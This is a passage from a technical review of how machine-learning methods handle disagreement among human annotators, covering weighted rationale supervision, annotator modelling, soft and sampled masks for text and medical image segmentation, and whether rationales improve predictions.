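Averaging the losses and using the consensus mask gave almost the same accuracy, as expected when the loss is absolute error. MAGI beat both, but by only 1.2 to 1.9 percentage points. The paper gives no error bars, but with 2,400 lung images in the test set, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.9 points, not counting variation from the choice of the 100 training images.

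RES-G, which blurs human masks before comparing them with the model's explanation, came within half a point of MAGI on both datasets without modelling any annotators. The paper's results for GRADIA, which also trains explanations with absolute error, suggest that details of the set-up matter more than these differences. On the lung images, GRADIA's results are identical to those for the consensus mask, but on the pancreas images its accuracy is 83.1%, lower than without rationales. The paper doesn't explain this gap of 5.7 points, which is larger than any of MAGI's gains over the other ways of combining masks.

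The annotators' differences were also partly artificial. Zhang, Gu and colleagues added noise to the masks by moving pixels in or out along the boundaries. This imitates differences in marking habits, such as how generously or cautiously people outline the same lesion, but not disagreement between people who rely on different evidence, so the results are weak evidence about that kind of disagreement.

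The paper also compares the generated masks directly with a reference, which is itself a 50% consensus. A consensus of MAGI's generated masks had a lower squared error than a simple consensus of the noisy masks, by 25% on lung images and 33% on pancreas images. The paper describes the reference as a consensus of the noisy masks, but then the simple consensus would have matched it perfectly, so the reference presumably came from the original masks. Either way, the test measures how well a method recovers what most people marked, so a generator that dropped a minority's marks could still score well.

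### How a model can choose its own teachers

Zhang, Gu and colleagues intend the learned weights to reduce the influence of noisy annotators. However, training adjusts the weights to minimise the explanation loss, which is a weighted average over annotators. For a given explanation, that average is smallest when all the weight is on the annotator the model already matches best, so training favours that annotator whether or not they are right.

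Suppose that, for the restaurant review, a classifier trained only on labels already relies on "soup" and "cold", with a score of 1 for each and 0 for everything else. Its explanation matches the first annotator's mask exactly, differs from the second's by 5 and differs from the third's by 2. With equal weights, the explanation loss is 2.33. Changing the explanation to match the majority mask ("cold" and "ignored") would reduce the loss to 1.67, so training pushes the classifier to take account of the waiter. With learned weights, training can reduce the loss to 0 without changing the explanation, by giving the first annotator all the weight.

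The effect reinforces itself. As the first annotator's weight grows, training pushes the classifier less to match the others, so their distances stay large. Once that weight passes ½, the first annotator outvotes all the others combined on every word.

This defeats much of the purpose of rationale supervision, which is to correct models that reach the right labels for the wrong reasons. If one annotator happens to share the model's shortcut, the model would learn mainly from that person. Annotators who mark at random would lose influence, as intended, but so would careful annotators whose reasons the model hasn't learned yet.

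Some annotators are easier for a model to match than others. Liu and colleagues trained a separate network on each of four radiologists' outlines of tumours at the back of the nose. The network trained on the fourth radiologist's outlines had a Dice score of 74.3% against that radiologist's outlines and 78.8% against the first radiologist's. Perhaps the first radiologist draws simpler or more regular outlines. Learned weights would probably favour the first radiologist even if the fourth's outlines were more accurate.

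MAGI's generator might create a similar problem. Training adjusts the settings of both the generator and the classifier to minimise the total loss, so the generator can reduce the explanation loss by producing masks that look like the classifier's current explanation. The generation loss limits this where a real mask exists, but nothing in the image limits it when the mask is missing. Zhang, Gu and colleagues write the explanation loss as depending only on the classifier and the weights, which suggests that they don't use this loss to train the generator, but they don't say so.

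The weights probably changed too little for this to matter in their tests. Training on 100 images in batches of 16 for 30 passes takes about 210 updates. Adam, the optimiser they used, typically changes each parameter by at most about the learning rate, here 0.0001, per update. If the same rate applied to the weights, four weights starting at 0.25 would each have moved by about 0.02 at most. Changes that small would neither shift all the weight to one annotator nor do much to suppress noisy ones. MAGI's gains may instead come from the generator smoothing out the noise, which would fit RES-G's similar results. Longer training could give quite different results.

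The paper has no safeguard against this beyond making the weights add up to 1. Its main text reports neither the learned weights nor a run with equal weights, which would be the simplest check. One possible safeguard is to add an entropy penalty, τ·Σwᵢ ln wᵢ, to the loss to discourage uneven weights. The best weights are then proportional to e^(−dᵢ/τ), where τ sets the strength of the penalty. In the restaurant example, τ = 5 gives the three annotators weights of 0.49, 0.18 and 0.33, and the best explanation is again "cold" and "ignored". With τ = 2, the first annotator gets a weight of 0.69 and alone determines the best explanation. The penalty limits the favouritism but doesn't remove it, and the developer has to choose its strength.

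Developers would have a better safeguard if they based the weights on evidence other than agreement with the model, such as repeat annotations, peer review, or accuracy on held-out data. Held-out data helps only if the model's shortcut fails on it. In Ross and colleagues' experiment with two sufficient rules, both rules would have scored perfectly on a test set from the same source.

Wang, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *MSE-Nets*, also use models' own predictions as training targets. They train one network per annotator on images of skin lesions and eyes. Where two annotators disagree about a pixel, they replace the label with the networks' prediction if the networks agree. They argue that a prediction is fairly reliable when networks with different starting values agree on it. But these networks learn from the same images and many of the same labels, so they can share errors, and a minority's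 marks are likely to disappear where the networks all predict the usual answer.

### Telling a person's habits from a property of the image

All these methods have to estimate how much of a disagreement comes from the annotators and how much from the image. Annotators who draw different edges around a tumour may have different habits, or the edge may not be visible in the image. The marks alone often fit both explanations, so each method needs an assumption to separate them.

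MAGI's matching step can create marking habits that no annotator has. Suppose four radiologists each switch at random between tight and loose outlines. If one latent vector starts out producing slightly smaller masks, the Hungarian algorithm will tend to pair it with the tightest real mask on every image, and training will make its masks smaller still. The vectors could end up representing a cautious annotator and a generous one, although none of the four is consistently either. Zhang, Gu and colleagues present generated masks in these two styles as evidence that MAGI learns individual patterns. Without annotators' names on the masks, nobody can check whether those patterns belong to real people.

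Liu and colleagues create consistent annotators deliberately. For LIDC-IDRI, they follow earlier work in ranking each image's four masks by area and assigning them to four "virtual annotators". They also use the dataset of tumours at the back of the nose, for which they know which radiologist drew each mask. The table shows how well several methods predicted individual annotators' masks, as average Dice scores:

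| | Lung, virtual annotators | Back of the nose, real radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each annotator | 88.8% | 78.7% |
| One confusion matrix per annotator | 87.5% | 79.6% |
| A confusion matrix per pixel | 87.7% | 79.9% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 90.3% | 82.1% |

Both confusion-matrix methods did worse than training four networks when the annotators were virtual, but about one point better when they were real radiologists. Estimating a matrix for each pixel added only 0.2 to 0.3 points on either dataset.

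Liu and colleagues' method, ProSeg, uses one latent variable for the annotator's preferences and another for the ambiguity of the image. On the real radiologists' annotations, adding only the preference variable raised one measure of personalisation by 1.3 points, and adding only the ambiguity variable raised it by 1.8. Adding both raised it by 2.4, less than the sum of the separate gains, so the two variables may partly capture the same thing. This is possible because ProSeg has a separate image encoder for each annotator, so a radiologist's habits can affect the variable meant to describe the image.

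Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process*, make the assumptions easier to see. They had three researchers outline the prostate in 6,644 ultrasound images, and a clinician then corrected the majority mask. Their model predicts that annotator a will mark a pixel with probability

Φ((τ + μₐ) ÷ √(1 + η² + σₐ²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. τ is the model's reference score for the pixel (unrelated to the τ in the entropy penalty), and η² is the uncertainty in that score. μₐ is the annotator's bias towards marking more or less, and σₐ² is their inconsistency. The estimated biases of the three researchers were 0.27, −1.04 and 0.77. For a pixel with a reference score of 0 and no uncertainty, the model gives them probabilities of 60%, 23% and 72% of marking it.

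The causes are hard to separate because different values in the formula can give the same predictions. For example, adding 1 to every reference score and subtracting 1 from every bias leaves all the predictions unchanged. Uncertainty about the image and inconsistency in the annotator appear only as a sum, so one can also rise as the other falls. Li and colleagues resolve both ambiguities by setting the clinician's bias and inconsistency to zero, so any real inconsistency in the clinician's outlines counts as uncertainty about the image. They also penalise biases that don't add up to zero, which makes the model less likely to estimate that all three researchers draw too much. The clinician's masks can't fully correct for such a shared bias, because they began as the researchers' majority mask.

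The model's probabilities were much more accurate than those of Pionono, an earlier annotator model. On the clinician's masks, its negative log-likelihood was 0.14, compared with 0.46 for Pionono. A lower value means the model gave higher probability to what the annotator did. Dice scores were about the same (0.843 and 0.850). The model is therefore useful for predicting how likely someone is to mark a pixel, but good predictions don't prove that it has attributed the disagreement to the right cause.

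*TAX*, by Cheng, Shiau and colleagues (2023), uses one set of image filters for each annotator and another set that all annotators share. During training, it assigns uncertain regions, mostly boundaries, to the annotator's own filters and everything else to the shared ones. It therefore treats differences at the boundaries as personal style by design, even where the boundary itself is unclear.

More recent methods often use prompts, which are learned inputs that determine whose style a single network imitates. *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation* (2026) traces this development from confusion matrices onwards. In *DiffOSeg*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) first train a model of the experts' consensus, then use prompts to produce each expert's version. A developer can then see both, but a prompt that reproduces an expert's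 masks doesn't show why the expert drew them that way.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Learn2Agree*, object to the confusion-matrix methods' assumption that each case has a true label. Physiotherapists who judge from video whether a patient's movements show pain or fear have no true label to consult, so there may be nothing to measure their errors against. Learn2Agree instead trains a classifier on everyone's labels and adjusts its output using a prediction of how much the annotators will agree. Wang, Gao and colleagues score the classifier by comparing its agreement with the annotators to the annotators' agreement with each other. This avoids inventing a true label, but the classifier still gives one output per case, and the score favors an output that agrees with the group as a whole over one that represents a minority.

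Collecting better data would help more than adding another assumption. Zhang, Tanno and colleagues suggest using information about the annotators, such as their years of experience, or a small set of carefully checked masks. Having each person outline the same image more than once would measure inconsistency directly. Li and colleagues interpret σₐ² as each researcher's inconsistency, but they estimate it from how poorly the model predicts that person's masks, without repeated outlines. Someone who follows a subtle rule that the network can't learn would look as inconsistent as someone who draws carelessly.

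## Training targets that keep the disagreement

A developer who doesn't know why annotators differ can keep their differences in the training target. The three main ways to do this are to use a soft mask as the target, to give the model a separate output for each annotator, and to train a generative model to sample whole masks that could each have come from one person. These methods differ in how much of the annotators' reasoning they preserve in training.

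### What a soft mask loses

A soft mask records the fraction of people who marked each token. This preserves more than a majority mask, which treats a token marked by one person in three the same as a token nobody marked. But a soft mask doesn't record which tokens were marked by the same person.

Two pairs of annotators might divide the same four words from the restaurant review in different ways. In pair A, one person marks the complaint about the food and the other marks the complaint about the service. In pair B, one person marks the words for the food and the service, and the other marks the words for what was wrong with them.

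| | soup | cold | waiter | ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A, one annotator | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pair A, the other | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pair B, one annotator | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pair B, the other | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Soft mask for either pair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If we number the words 1 to 4, the masks {1,2} and {3,4} average to the same target as {1,3} and {2,4}, or as one mask that highlights all four words and another that highlights none. A model trained on the soft mask can't learn that "soup" goes with "cold", because the target is the same whether or not it does. If the developer later samples masks by including each word with probability ½, only one sample in eight will match either annotator in pair A.

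Training on each annotator's mask separately doesn't help if the model still gives each word a single score, because squared error and cross-entropy then average the masks. The average loses the joint distribution, which is how often each combination of words was marked. Four words have 16 possible masks, so the joint distribution takes 15 numbers to describe, while the soft mask has only four. Recording just how often each pair of words was marked together would be enough to distinguish the two cases, because each annotator in pair A marks both "soup" and "cold" or neither, while each annotator in pair B marks only one of them.

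Attention supervision loses more information about disagreement, because developers usually rescale the soft mask to add up to 1. If only four words are marked, each gets a target of 0.25, whether all the annotators marked those four words or only half did. The rescaled mask shows which words have more support than others, but not whether the annotators agreed.

### A separate output for each annotator

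In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out that when different people annotate different items, majority labels can be inconsistent even if each annotator is consistent. For example, two posts may contain the same phrase, but one is labelled hateful and the other acceptable only because the second went to more tolerant annotators.

Their solution gives a BERT model one small output layer per annotator on top of a shared text encoder. The loss skips missing labels, so each layer learns only from the posts its annotator labelled, while the encoder learns from everyone's labels. They tested this on 27,665 Gab posts, which 18 people had labelled as hate speech or not, with at least three labels per post. To compare it with a model trained on majority labels, they took a majority vote over the 18 predictions.

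| Model | F1 on the majority label | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 |
| A separate network per annotator | 53.5 | 158.4 |
| One shared output layer with a score per annotator | 56.9 | 22.8 |
| A separate output layer per annotator | 59.5 | 22.3 |

Voting after training worked slightly better than voting before it and took almost no extra computation. Training a separate network for each annotator worked worst, probably because some annotators had labelled too few posts.

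The output layers had the same weakness on a second dataset, in which 82 people labelled emotions in Reddit comments. The multi-output model beat the majority model on only two of six emotions. Some annotators had never marked a particular emotion as present, so their layers had no positive examples of it to learn from. After Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues removed the 29 people with fewer than 1,000 annotations, the multi-output model beat the majority model on four of the six emotions, though most of the differences were within the variation between runs.

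On the Gab posts, the variance across the 18 outputs also correlated better with the annotators' actual variance than two standard measures of a model's uncertainty did. But a single-output model trained to predict the amount of disagreement did about equally well, with a correlation of 0.47. A developer who only wants to know which items are contentious therefore doesn't need to model each annotator, though separate outputs are useful when it matters who disagrees with whom.

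These experiments used labels, but the design extends to masks. With a separate set of word scores for each annotator, the model can learn {soup, cold} for one person in pair A and {waiter, ignored} for the other, which preserves both rationales. This works only if each person is consistent. If someone marks the food in half of such reviews and the service in the other half, and nothing in the text predicts which, all four words would get a score of 0.5, and the averaging problem would recur within that person's output. Rationales also make the shortage of data worse, because people highlight words in only some of the posts they label.

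Grouping annotators can reduce the shortage. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters annotators who tend to agree and models each cluster instead of each person. Across several subjective language tasks, this outperformed both majority labels and one model per annotator. A developer using rationales would have to decide whether to cluster people by their labels or their reasons, which could give quite different groups.

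Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2026), in *Fine-Grained Perspectives*, extend the idea to written reasons. They used VariErr, whose four annotators explained every label, and gave the model a learned embedding for each annotator along with that person's age, gender, nationality and education. The model predicts each annotator's labels and then generates an explanation on that annotator's behalf. Label F1 rose to 93.9, from 70.5 in their earlier system, which had no explanations. They credit the explanations for the gain, but this is unlikely, because learning to explain couldn't have improved the label classifier. In the better of their two versions, they froze the classifier before training the explanation generator, and in the other, no gradient passes between the classifier and the generator. Some other change in the set-up must account for most of the gain.

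On 50 test items, the generated explanations had an average semantic similarity of about 0.5 to the annotators' own. Sarumi and colleagues don't report whether an explanation generated for one annotator is closer to that person's real explanation than to the other three annotators' explanations, which is the comparison that would show personalisation.

### Models that sample whole masks

A generative model can preserve the links between words or pixels without knowing who drew which mask. *A Probabilistic U-Net for Segmentation of Ambiguous Images* (Kohl, Romera-Paredes and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a patch of fur under a sofa that could belong to a cat or a dog. A model that scores each pixel separately makes every pixel 50% cat and 50% dog, whereas a person would label the whole patch as one animal.

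Their model adds a random choice to a U-Net, a standard network for outlining objects. The choice is a point z in a space of about six dimensions, where each position stands for one way of drawing the mask. To produce a mask for a new image:

1. A "prior" network looks at the image and outputs a normal distribution P over positions.
2. The model draws one position z at random from P.
3. The last few layers of the U-Net combine z with the image features and output a complete mask.

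Every pixel depends on the same z, so the whole mask follows one interpretation. Drawing a new z gives another mask and requires rerunning only the last few layers.

Training needs a way to connect positions with masks. A "posterior" network sees the image together with one expert's mask and outputs a second distribution, Q, over the positions that could have produced that mask. The model draws z from Q, generates a mask and compares it with the expert's:

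loss = cross-entropy(generated mask, expert's mask) + β × KL(Q ‖ P)

The first term makes z encode which version the expert drew. The second term, weighted by β, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from P. Minimizing it pulls the two distributions together, so P, which is not given a mask as input, learns to cover the positions of all the experts' masks. For pair A, one region of the space could produce {1,2} and another {3,4}.

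Kohl and colleagues score such models with the energy distance, which compares a set of sampled masks S with the annotators' masks Y:

D² = 2·E[d(S, Y)] − E[d(S, S′)] − E[d(Y, Y′)]

Here d is 1 minus the intersection-over-union of two masks, E is an average over random draws, and S′ and Y′ are second draws from the same sources. The measure falls when samples resemble the annotators' masks and when they vary as much as those masks do. For pair A it gives these results:

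| What the model outputs | D² |
|---|---|
| {1,2} half the time and {3,4} half the time | 0 |
| Each word independently, with probability ½ | 0.13 |
| {1,3} half the time and {2,4} half the time | 0.33 |
| Always {1,2} | 0.50 |
| Always all four words | 0.50 |

The first three models have the same soft mask but different energy distances. However, the energy distance also favors variety for its own sake. A model that includes words at random scores far better than one that always gives one annotator's exact reasons, although seven in eight of the random masks match no annotator's reasons.

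On the LIDC-IDRI lung scans, the Probabilistic U-Net had a lower energy distance than four alternatives, including a set of separately trained networks, whenever the models drew four or more samples. Kohl and colleagues also randomly relabelled objects in street photographs to create 32 versions with known frequencies, from 10.9% down to 0.5%. Their model reproduced even the rare versions at close to the right rates.

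The model may reproduce real minority opinions less accurately. In one lung scan that Kohl and colleagues examine in detail, three radiologists outlined a lesion and the fourth saw none. The three outlines lay within one standard deviation of the centre of P, but the fourth radiologist's empty mask lay almost four standard deviations out, where random draws seldom land. Kohl and colleagues consider the low probability of "no lesion" reasonable because only one radiologist in four held that view. But a model that reproduced the panel would draw an empty mask about a quarter of the time.

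Later models apply the same idea with different generators. *A Probabilistic Segment Anything Model for Ambiguity-Aware Medical Image Segmentation* (Ward and Imran, 2025) adds prior and posterior networks to Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that outlines whatever object the user points to. Liu and colleagues' ProSeg has separate variables for the annotator and the image, so it can sample either varied masks or masks in one expert's style. ProSeg had a lower energy distance than the Probabilistic U-Net, at 0.108 versus 0.217 on lung scans and 0.218 versus 0.361 on the tumours at the back of the nose.

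Wu, Bhosale and colleagues (2026) use diffusion in *Volumetric Directional Diffusion*. In diffusion, the method behind many image generators, a network learns to turn random noise into an image in small steps. They first train an ordinary network on consensus masks. Then, for each training scan, they pick one expert's mask at random, subtract the network's consensus prediction, add noise to the difference, and train a second network to recover the original difference. To generate a mask, the model starts with the consensus prediction plus pure noise and gradually removes the noise. Each starting noise leads to a different mask.

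| Dataset | Energy distance, Probabilistic U-Net | Energy distance, Wu and colleagues | Best-match Dice, Probabilistic U-Net | Best-match Dice, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs (LIDC-IDRI) | 0.547 | 0.208 | 0.730 | 0.803 |
| Kidneys (KiTS21) | 0.963 | 0.196 | 0.591 | 0.915 |
| Multiple sclerosis (ISBI 2015) | 0.560 | 0.480 | 0.767 | 0.635 |

Best-match Dice compares each expert's mask with the closest of 16 samples. On the multiple sclerosis scans, the newer model's samples had a better overall spread but matched individual experts' masks less closely. Sampling can also do worse than predicting a single mask. On the lung scans, an ordinary three-dimensional network that always gives one mask had an energy distance of 0.474, better than the Probabilistic U-Net's.

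Starting from a consensus suits organs and tumours because experts mostly agree on the location and differ at the edges, as Wu and colleagues note in motivating the design. It would suit rationales less well. In pair A the two people mark entirely different words, so there is no shared core to vary, and a consensus would contain either no words or every word that either person marked. The Probabilistic U-Net doesn't assume a consensus, but it learns from thousands of images with four masks each, whereas a model of highlighted words would have only two or three sets of highlights per post in *HateXplain*.

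### Fused, averaged and sampled masks

Developers can also expose an ordinary model to disagreement by picking one annotator's mask at random each time an image is used in training, much as SampleOneAgg picks a voting rule. *Label fusion and training methods for reliable representation of inter-rater uncertainty* (Lemay, Gros and colleagues, 2022) compared this method with training on STAPLE masks and on averaged masks. The researchers used 40 spinal cord scans, each annotated by four experts, and 15 scans of multiple sclerosis patients, each annotated by seven. They repeated the training on many random splits of the data.

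They trained on each kind of mask in two ways. The conventional way rounds every mask to 0s and 1s and uses a Dice loss, so an averaged mask becomes a majority mask. The other, SoftSeg, keeps fractional values, treats the task as regression and uses an output function that doesn't push scores towards 0 or 1.

The main outcome was calibration. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it is 90% confident. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy across groups of pixels with similar confidence, weighted by the number of pixels in each group.

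| Training | Calibration error, spinal cord | Calibration error, multiple sclerosis |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 16.2% | 20.4% |
| SoftSeg | 2.9% | 2.4% |

Each figure is an average over the three kinds of mask. Conventional models were overconfident whichever masks they trained on, including randomly sampled ones. The training data contained the disagreement, but the Dice loss, which favours a hard mask, removed it.

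SoftSeg models trained on STAPLE masks were among the best calibrated, even though each of those masks merged the experts into one outline. Models trained on averaged masks, which contain the most information about disagreement, were underconfident. This is partly because Lemay and colleagues measured accuracy against the STAPLE mask. If three of four experts mark a pixel, STAPLE includes it, and the model gives it a score of 0.75, that score matches the experts' split exactly. But on such pixels the model is always right by the STAPLE mask and only 75% confident, so it counts as underconfident.

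The scoring doesn't explain everything, because averaging still overestimated the spread of the experts' own marks when that spread was compared with each model's total uncertainty. On the multiple sclerosis scans, the average error was 5.2 for averaged masks, 3.4 for random sampling and 3.0 for STAPLE, on the same scale. Random sampling also matched the average of the experts' masks better, pixel by pixel, than training on that average did. The two methods should be equivalent in the long run with squared error, but SoftSeg uses a different loss.

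No kind of mask gave the highest accuracy on both datasets. STAPLE masks did so on the spinal cord dataset, where scoring against a STAPLE reference favoured them. On the multiple sclerosis scans, most differences in Dice were not significant, but conventional training did significantly worse with randomly sampled masks than with STAPLE masks (50.6% against 54.9%). The training method affected calibration much more than the method of combining masks did.

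### Hard and soft targets for hate speech

Muscato and colleagues ran the most direct comparison for text. They used *HateXplain* and the Portuguese HateBRXplain with two methods of supervision, Eilertsen and colleagues' attention loss and masked rationale prediction, in which the model learns to fill in hidden parts of the human mask before it learns to classify. They combined these with three kinds of target:

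- Hard targets pair the majority label with the majority mask.
- Intermediate targets keep the majority label but replace the mask with the union mask, with randomly chosen tokens, or with every token.
- Soft targets pair the annotators' label distribution with the soft mask, and they tried several losses for these.

The table shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the annotators' label distribution (lower is better). Ranges cover different losses.

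| Target | Attention, HateXplain | Attention, HateBRXplain | Masked prediction, HateXplain | Masked prediction, HateBRXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label, majority mask | 0.180 | 0.061 | 0.125 | 0.056 |
| Hard label, union mask | 0.124 | 0.063 | 0.134 | 0.068 |
| Hard label, random tokens | 0.131 | 0.061 | – | – |
| Soft label, soft mask | 0.118–0.120 | 0.048–0.049 | 0.139 | 0.064–0.066 |

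In the first column, soft targets reduced the divergence by about a third, from 0.180 to 0.118. Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer targets capture variation in labels and rationales better, and that they perform better on both hard and soft measures.

Their own controls make this hard to accept for *HateXplain*. Union masks with hard labels achieved 90% of the improvement, and random tokens achieved 79%. A union mask includes the words people disagreed about but doesn't show how many people marked each one, and random tokens should contain even less information about the disagreement. Most of the gain therefore probably didn't come from the annotators' disagreement. However, the paper doesn't say where the random tokens came from. The model trained on them had a token F1 of 0.635, close to the 0.651 for majority masks, which is surprisingly high if the tokens could be any words in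 the post. If the researchers drew them from words that annotators had marked, this control is weaker than it sounds.

A different mask may have changed the label distribution by making the model less confident. Suppose annotators are unanimous on half the posts and split two to one on the rest. A model that always gives the majority label a probability of 1 has an average divergence of 0.095. One that always gives it 0.85 has an average of 0.057, even though it also treats unanimous and disputed posts alike. Accuracy on *HateXplain* fell from 0.696 with majority masks to 0.674 with union masks and 0.659 with random tokens, which would be consistent with lower confidence. Scaling down the confidence of the model trained on hard targets would be a useful further control.

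On HateBRXplain, by contrast, only soft targets reduced the divergence, from 0.061 to about 0.048. Union masks and random tokens made no difference. The soft condition changed the label, the mask and often the loss together, so it is unclear which change helped. Soft labels are the likelier cause, since the measure is about labels. Testing this would require training on soft labels with majority masks and on hard labels with soft masks. The closest reported result is for the original *HateXplain* model, which uses hard labels and soft masks. Its divergence was 0.161, but it also differs from the other models in other ways.

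With masked rationale prediction, by contrast, union and soft targets both increased the divergence on both datasets. On *HateXplain*, this method with ordinary majority targets scored 0.125, nearly as low as the best soft-target result with attention.

The quality of the highlights depended heavily on the loss. With soft targets and the attention method, token F1 on *HateXplain* was 0.474 with one loss, well below the result for majority masks, and 0.681 with another, slightly above it. On HateBRXplain, soft targets scored 0.322 and 0.655 with these losses, both below the 0.745 for majority masks. Majority masks also gave the highest AUPRC on HateBRXplain under both methods. Soft targets gave the best accuracy on that dataset under both methods, but the larger gain, from 0.902 to 0.918, amounts to about 11 more correct classifications among some 700 test comments.

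All of these results come from a single random seed. Muscato and colleagues also report only the best configurations, and they tried more losses for soft targets than for hard ones, which gave the soft condition more chances of a lucky run. Their significance tests compare each hard measure with its soft counterpart, such as accuracy with soft accuracy, across about ten configurations. They found no significant differences on *HateXplain* and several on HateBRXplain, but a difference between two measures doesn't show whether soft targets train a better model.

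A model can diverge less from the annotators' split and still choose the minority's label, as one example from Muscato and colleagues shows. Two annotators called a post about immigration hate speech and one called it offensive. The model trained on hard targets chose hate speech and highlighted the six words in the majority mask. The model trained on soft targets highlighted all nine words that anybody had marked, and gave "offensive" a probability of 0.7 and "hate speech" 0.3. Muscato and colleagues present this as evidence that soft training captures more diverse rationales. The model did include everyone's words, but its predicted split is nearly the reverse of the real one. Its divergence is about 0.10, compared with 0.19 for a model that was certain of the majority's label.

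### When the system must give one answer

A moderation system has to keep a post or remove it, and a surgeon needs one outline to cut along. If annotators agree on the label and differ only in their reasons, the system can give that label and show more than one reason for it. If they disagree on the label and the training target keeps that disagreement, the developer has three options.

The system can report the disagreement. Kohl and colleagues suggest passing several complete masks to the next stage of a diagnosis, where they could prompt a further test or let a doctor with more information choose among them. The same could work for text, where showing {soup, cold} and {waiter, ignored} as two separate reasons would tell a reader more than highlighting all four words equally faintly. Language models can also report a split directly when prompted. In *Bridging the Gap*, Muscato, Li and colleagues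 (2025) prompted four open models to predict either individual annotators' labels or the overall distribution for offensive posts. This was workable without examples in the prompt, but with examples the models often failed to produce the full range of human judgments. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, so current ones may do better.

The system can also defer disputed cases to a person. The outputs of Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues' model suggest that this would catch many errors. The variance across the model's predictions of each annotator's label, which can't exceed 0.25, averaged 0.170 when the majority prediction was wrong and 0.049 when it was right. Conformal sets that contain both labels could also trigger a review. Deferring works well when the reviewer can find out something the annotators didn't know. But when the dispute is about values, the reviewer is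 just one more annotator, judging the post by their own standard.

Finally, the system can decide by a stated rule. When Wu and colleagues need a single mask, they keep the pixels that appear in at least half of the samples, a majority vote over simulated annotators. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest a rule that accounts for how serious the errors are. In their data, uncertain "not hateful" predictions were often wrong, so a platform could treat those posts as hateful.

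*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) has the developer choose explicitly whose judgments count. The developer specifies a jury, for example by reserving some seats for people from the group that a post targets. The system repeatedly fills the seats with matching annotators from the dataset and predicts how each would judge the post. It averages the predictions within each jury, and the median across juries is the verdict. The developer can change the jury's composition without retraining the model, and doing so can change the verdict.

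A rule applied after training has the same faults as one applied before it. A majority vote over predicted masks can still select a combination of words that no annotator marked, and a jury can still outvote someone with a good reason. But other people can see the rule and argue about it, and the developer can replace it without collecting the annotations again.

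## Measuring what the choice of rule does to a model

An aggregation rule can affect a model only through rationale supervision. If training on rationales barely changes a model's predictions, replacing a majority mask with a union mask won't change them much either, and the choice of rule will mostly affect how the model's explanations look.

### Whether rationales improve predictions

Early results were modest. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, trained one BERT model to select a rationale and a second to classify the text from that rationale. They used datasets for reading comprehension (MultiRC), fact checking (FEVER) and natural language inference (e-SNLI).

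| Accuracy (%) | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without rationales | 68.1 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| Ordinary rationale supervision | 67.0 | 90.7 | 87.8 |
| Best variant | 71.2 | 91.5 | 90.1 |

Ordinary supervision made the model less accurate on two of the three datasets. The best variant on each dataset gained 3.1, 1.3 and 0.4 points over BERT alone. Carton and colleagues picked it from 72 variants on each of the first two datasets and 36 on the third, so these gains are probably somewhat inflated.

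One experiment bears on the choice between union and intersection. A BERT model was 74% accurate when it read only the human rationales from MultiRC, compared with 68% when it read the full passages. Deleting about 40% of the rationale words at random eliminated this advantage, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. This favours the union mask, which keeps doubtful words, over the intersection mask, which drops sound ones. However, the added words were random, and the disputed words in a real union mask could be more misleading. A model with attention supervision also still reads the whole text, so omitting a word from the mask harms its accuracy less.

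The best MultiRC variant weighted marked words five times as heavily as unmarked ones. With three annotators per passage, rounding the scores at that weight would produce the union mask.

Rationales should help most when they contain something the model can't easily work out from the labels. Hase and Bansal (2022), in *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, built an artificial task of this kind. Each input was a list of numbers, and the label depended on which of two numbers appeared more often. A code at the start of the list determined which two, and the explanations listed the pairs that each code could refer to. A model that could look up explanations from the training data reached over 98% accuracy, about 37 points more than a model without them. A model trained on ten times as much data without explanations reached only 87%. But in a longer version of the paper, Hase and Bansal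 (2021) tried the method on three real language datasets and found no improvement.

Larger models don't benefit on every task either. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 language model, on 18 tasks, with and without a written rationale before each answer. Rationales raised accuracy by more than 40 points on all four maths datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks. When they replaced the rationales with meaningless filler of the same length, the losses disappeared, so the content of the rationales had caused them. GPT-3.5 wrote these rationales, so the experiment provides little evidence about human disagreement. Still, when two other people wrote the prompts for GPT-3.5, the new rationales helped and harmed the same tasks, so the task seems to have mattered more than the details of the rationales.

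### Union and intersection masks in four models

Kamp and colleagues tested attention supervision on 14 tasks drawn from six datasets. They used four small transformers (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo) and trained each three times per task. Supervision raised the average F1 in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task. The whole 95% confidence interval indicated a gain in ten combinations and a loss in six. BERT gained most in recognising arguments about unfamiliar topics, where its F1 rose from 0.69 to 0.79. The other three models did slightly worse on that task with rationales than without.

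For *HateXplain*, they trained on both union and intersection masks and reported each gain as a ratio, the F1 with rationales divided by the F1 without. Multiplying the ratio by the F1 without rationales gives the approximate F1 of the supervised model:

| | Union: F1 without → with rationales | Ratio | Intersection: F1 without → with rationales | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.660 → 0.667 | 1.01 | 0.673 → 0.666 | 0.99 |
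| Pythia | 0.582 → 0.623 | 1.07 | 0.621 → 0.640 | 1.03 |
| ModernBERT | 0.499 → 0.609 | 1.22 | 0.547 → 0.624 | 1.14 |
| GPT-Neo | 0.542 → 0.553 | 1.02 | 0.541 → 0.552 | 1.02 |

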